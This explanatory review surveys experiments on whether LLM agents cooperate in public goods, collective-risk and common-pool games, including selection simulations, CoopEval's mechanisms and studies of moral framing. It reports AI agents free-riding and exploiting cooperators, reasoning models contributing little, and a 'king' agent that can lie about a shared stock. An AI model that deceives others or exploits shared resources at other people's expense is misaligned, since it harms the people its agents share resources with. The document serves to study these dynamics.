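| Game | A cooperator | A defector | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | Contributes 1 point | Keeps the point | Contributions double, and all players share them equally |
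| Collective risk dilemma | Gives up 1 point to prevent a disaster | Keeps the point | Everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes, otherwise nothing |
| Common pool resource | Takes half of an equal share of the stock | Takes a full equal share | The remaining stock regrows, and recovers fully if everyone cooperated |

Players learn how many of the others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

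The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either a Collective or a Selfish strategy, using four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". Each model first described its strategy in words and then translated it into a program. Programs can play without further calls to the model, so hundreds can play in one game, and a developer can read them before use. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game, for a total of 9,216.

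A fixed program can still react to other players. One typical Collective strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes to the public good in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. This resembles a deontological rule that applies when most others have cooperated. In a group of 64, 32 players with this strategy would keep contributing for the whole game alongside 32 free riders. Each contributor would get 1 point per round, the same as if nobody contributed, while each free rider would get 2. With 33 free riders, the other 31 players would contribute only in the first round.

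The Collective prompts affected the three models differently. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible opponent histories in a short four-player game. In the public goods game, the Collective strategies of Claude and GPT cooperated in 68% and 67% of cases, but Gemini's cooperated in only 39%. The Selfish strategies cooperated in 8–14%. Wording also mattered in the resource game, where strategies written in response to the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish strategies than to the other Collective ones for all three models.

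### Group size and the share of selfish strategies

The researchers then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored welfare from 0%, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100%, the highest. In the public goods game, this score is the share of moves in which players contributed.

Welfare in that game collapsed for Claude and GPT when only around 40% of the strategies were Collective. In groups with a Selfish majority, GPT's strategies contributed almost nothing. Gemini's strategies did well even when all of them were Selfish, because many started by cooperating. A model that writes less cooperative strategies when asked to be altruistic may therefore still be safer if many users ask for selfish ones.

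In the collective risk dilemma, welfare is highest when exactly half the group contributes, since further contributions are wasted. Claude's groups did well with about 40% Collective strategies, while GPT's needed 45% and Gemini's 50%. Groups with a Selfish majority did worse as they grew. One reason may be that a single contribution rarely decides the outcome in a large group. If the others each contribute at random half the time, one player's contribution decides the outcome in 37.5% of rounds in a group of four, but in only 10% in a group of 64. An agent trained on the kindness reward would contribute regardless of what the others did and add to the waste. A utilitarian agent would have to predict how many others will contribute.

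Group size affected Gemini's strategies most in the resource game. They did well in groups of four, whatever the mix, but groups of 64 reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective. Claude and GPT kept welfare high at all sizes in fully Collective groups, but not in groups with a Selfish majority. If the stock starts full, one defector among four players reduces it to 84% of its full level in the next round. One defector among 64 reduces it only to 99%, so the other players have little reason to react.

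### Selection in favour of exploiters

Users may also change their agents if other people's agents earn more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's agent plays four games in groups of either 4 or 64. The user then compares earnings with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is 50% if both earned the same and rises to 73% if the other user earned more by the largest possible amount. Occasional random changes keep any combination of model and attitude from disappearing permanently.

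The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk dilemma | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in all three games when groups were large. The 23% score in the collective risk dilemma is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed, so it is not a partial success. A group scores lowest when it falls one contribution short of the threshold.

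Copying removes unconditional contributors quickly. In a public goods game with 64 players, a contributor gets back 0.03 of each point it contributes, so it earns 0.97 points less per round than a free rider. Under this copying rule, unconditional contributors would fall from half the population to about 1% in roughly 30 generations. Many of the 11% of users who remained Collective probably survived because their agents also stopped contributing once most others had.

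Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to group selection. Small groups are more likely to consist only of Collective agents, and if these groups earn much more than others, users copy their members. Group selection cannot be the whole explanation, because unconditional contributors would lose 0.5 points per round in groups of four and would disappear almost as fast as in large groups. The results also hardly changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, although playing more games makes lucky groupings matter less.

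The agents' reactions to each other seem more important. In a group of four, one additional cooperator can lead conditional strategies to keep cooperating, including some that a user requested as selfish. The 65% contribution rate supports this, because even if the Collective agents had contributed every time, the Selfish ones must have contributed in about 40% of their moves.

In the public goods game, strengthening selection by making the copying rule four times as sensitive to payoffs lowered the Collective share in groups of four from 40% to 18% and welfare from 65% to 49%.

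Tennant and colleagues have not tested agents with moral rewards under this kind of selection, since every agent in their sixteen-agent population kept its reward throughout. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether training towards prosocial outcomes would change their result. Such training might slow the spread of selfish agents, because a user could no longer make a cooperative model selfish by changing one word in the prompt, though the user could still switch to a different model.

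### Weak reciprocity when many act at once

Reciprocity can weaken even in small groups. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation in games with two and three players. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In its public goods game, three players can each contribute 1 point, and the total grows by half before all three share it.

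The researchers told six models to maximise their own points and paired them in every combination. They tested these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see these partners' recent moves. A fuller version also shows what the partners' earlier partners had done.
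- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator move for them. Its published plan can make cooperation depend on how many players delegate.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments between them that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, the models write proposals and vote on them. The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the average model achieved, where 0% is the payoff from mutual defection and 100% the payoff from full cooperation:

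| Mechanism | Two players | Three players | Two players after selection | Three players after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 98% | 99% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

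Adding a third player more than halved the benefit of repetition, although a patient player has the same reason to cooperate in the two-player prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. Defecting brings 1 extra point in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 in the public goods game. If the others then defect for good, the player loses as much in every later round as it gained by defecting. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile in both games if the chance of another round is above 50%.

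The difference must come from how the models play. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game, and a group of three is more likely than a pair to include a first-round defector. A cooperator cannot retaliate against the defector without also hurting the third player.

Contracts avoid this problem because the payments can make cooperation the better move whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have done this. But contracts need somebody to enforce them. These games also have one obvious best outcome, whereas agents in the fishing experiment by Huang and colleagues had to work out a sustainable catch, and enforced contracts did not help there.

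The models also differed. Each cell below gives a model's average points in the two-player game and then in the three-player game. Full cooperation is worth 2 and 1.5 points:

| Model | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.81 / 1.18 | 1.54 / 1.10 | 2.08 / 1.33 | 1.89 / 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.77 / 1.16 | 1.32 / 1.01 | 1.94 / 1.33 | 2.00 / 1.61 |
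| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.77 / 1.20 | 1.13 / 1.01 | 2.00 / 1.33 | 2.00 / 1.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.82 / 1.16 | 1.41 / 1.05 | 1.92 / 1.22 | 1.83 / 1.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 / 1.14 | 1.58 / 1.13 | 1.31 / 1.06 | 1.61 / 1.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.70 / 1.16 | 1.48 / 1.22 | 1.75 / 1.16 | 1.72 / 1.78 |

These figures are points earned, so they do not directly measure how often a model cooperated. Claude earned 0.85 under contracts, less than if everybody had defected, because it accepted contracts that required it to pay the others. This figure varied widely between repetitions of the experiment. GPT-4o did badly under mediation because it often failed to delegate.

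The "after selection" columns come from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Selection removed the little cooperation there was without a mechanism, but increased cooperation to nearly 100% with repetition, mediation or contracts, the opposite of what happened in the groups of 64. Selection favours exploiters only when exploiting others earns more, and here the other players could respond to a defection or prevent it by agreement. The comparison with the larger experiment is limited because every model in *CoopEval* had the same instruction to maximise its own points. Selection removed models that played badly, whereas users in the larger experiment could also choose between cooperative and selfish instructions.

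Tennant and colleagues have tested moral rewards only in two-player games, so not under this pressure. *Pedagogical Games* used moral rewards in repeated public goods games, but its main result concerns harmful actions in unrelated environments. Tewolde and colleagues name fine-tuned agents as an open question for their mechanisms.

### Imperfect information about who did what

Reputation was the weakest mechanism in *CoopEval*, although it should help when partners change. The models defected in 80–100% of cases against partners who had defected in the previous round, as reciprocity requires. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record brought little benefit.

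As in the 2019 experiment with selfish learners, the simpler reputation system makes a player that retaliates look like a defector. The fuller version includes enough information to distinguish retaliators from defectors, yet the models cooperated even less with it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the additional history, or the way the prompt presented it, hurt cooperation more than it helped.

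The groups of Willis and colleagues had even less information, because a count of cooperators does not identify anyone.

Agents can also receive false information. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a stock that doubles after each round up to a fixed limit. In one version, a "king" moves last and may take everything that is left. In another, the king also tells the others how large the stock is and may lie. Without a king, five of six models preserved the stock for all 12 rounds in every run. With a king who made no announcement, only GPT-4o preserved it in every run, and four models never did. When the king could lie, GPT-4o succeeded in three of five runs. The king's power to take the remaining stock did more damage than its announcements, but four models already failed in every run without announcements, so the experiment could hardly have detected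 a further effect of lying.

Experiments have only partly tested moral rewards under this pressure. The small neural networks in the sixteen-agent experiment did not see whom a partner's last move was against, while the language models that Tennant and colleagues trained always saw their only opponent's previous move. A false report about a shared stock could also lead a utilitarian agent to take too much or too little, even if it had really learned to maximise the total.

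### Free-riding by reasoning models

A public goods game can let players punish individuals while still contributing themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in each of 15 rounds. Contributions grew by 60% before the players shared them. Each round, an agent could join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, it could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give that member 1. The agents saw individual contributions, but the program changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could track another from round to round.

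The prompts set no goal. The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding:

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
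| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in a similar earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. They punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the reverse. Llama joined the group with sanctions in nearly every round. The model that free-rode most, o1-mini, joined it only 28% of the time, so it was seldom subject to sanctions.

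Every reasoning model contributed less than every traditional one, but the table does not show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the models also differ in size and training.

The distinction between models with and without reasoning is even less clear in newer models. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected in single games even without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. These models were instructed to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no such instruction, which may explain part of the difference. In either case, a morally trained agent may meet partners that do not cooperate by default.

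### Moral language against payoffs

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether describing the moral stakes is enough to make a language model cooperate. The study used nine models in two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so its results do not show what would happen in larger groups. In one of the three moral contexts, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing companies can violate users' privacy, and in the third, they can use a production process that harms the environment. The main opponents always cooperated or always defected, and in half the conditions a low payoff could end the game early.

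Moral contexts made every model cooperate more than a neutral description did, but by very different amounts. Cooperation rose from 33% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini, from 20% to 68% for GPT-4o, from 34% to 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 0% to 8% for Qwen3-235B. Whether a model was a reasoning or traditional one does not explain this order, since the reasoning model o3-mini reached 47% and the traditional DeepSeek-V3 only 23%. All the models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game.

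Backmann and colleagues call the cooperation rate a morality score, but the rate falls whether an agent defects unprovoked or in retaliation. Half of the fixed opponents always defected, so an agent that copied its opponent's last move would score only a little over 50%, while one that always cooperated, even with defectors, would score 100%. Claude's 56% may therefore partly reflect reciprocity. In the moral contexts, its moves matched its opponent's previous move 76% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o-mini and about half the time for an agent that always made the same move. The utilitarian agents of 2023 would also score higher than an agent that retaliates.

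Most models cooperated most when they had signed a contract and least when users' privacy was at stake. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated business partners better than competitors. The two settings also differ in that breaking the contract hurts the other player, while violating privacy hurts people outside the game.
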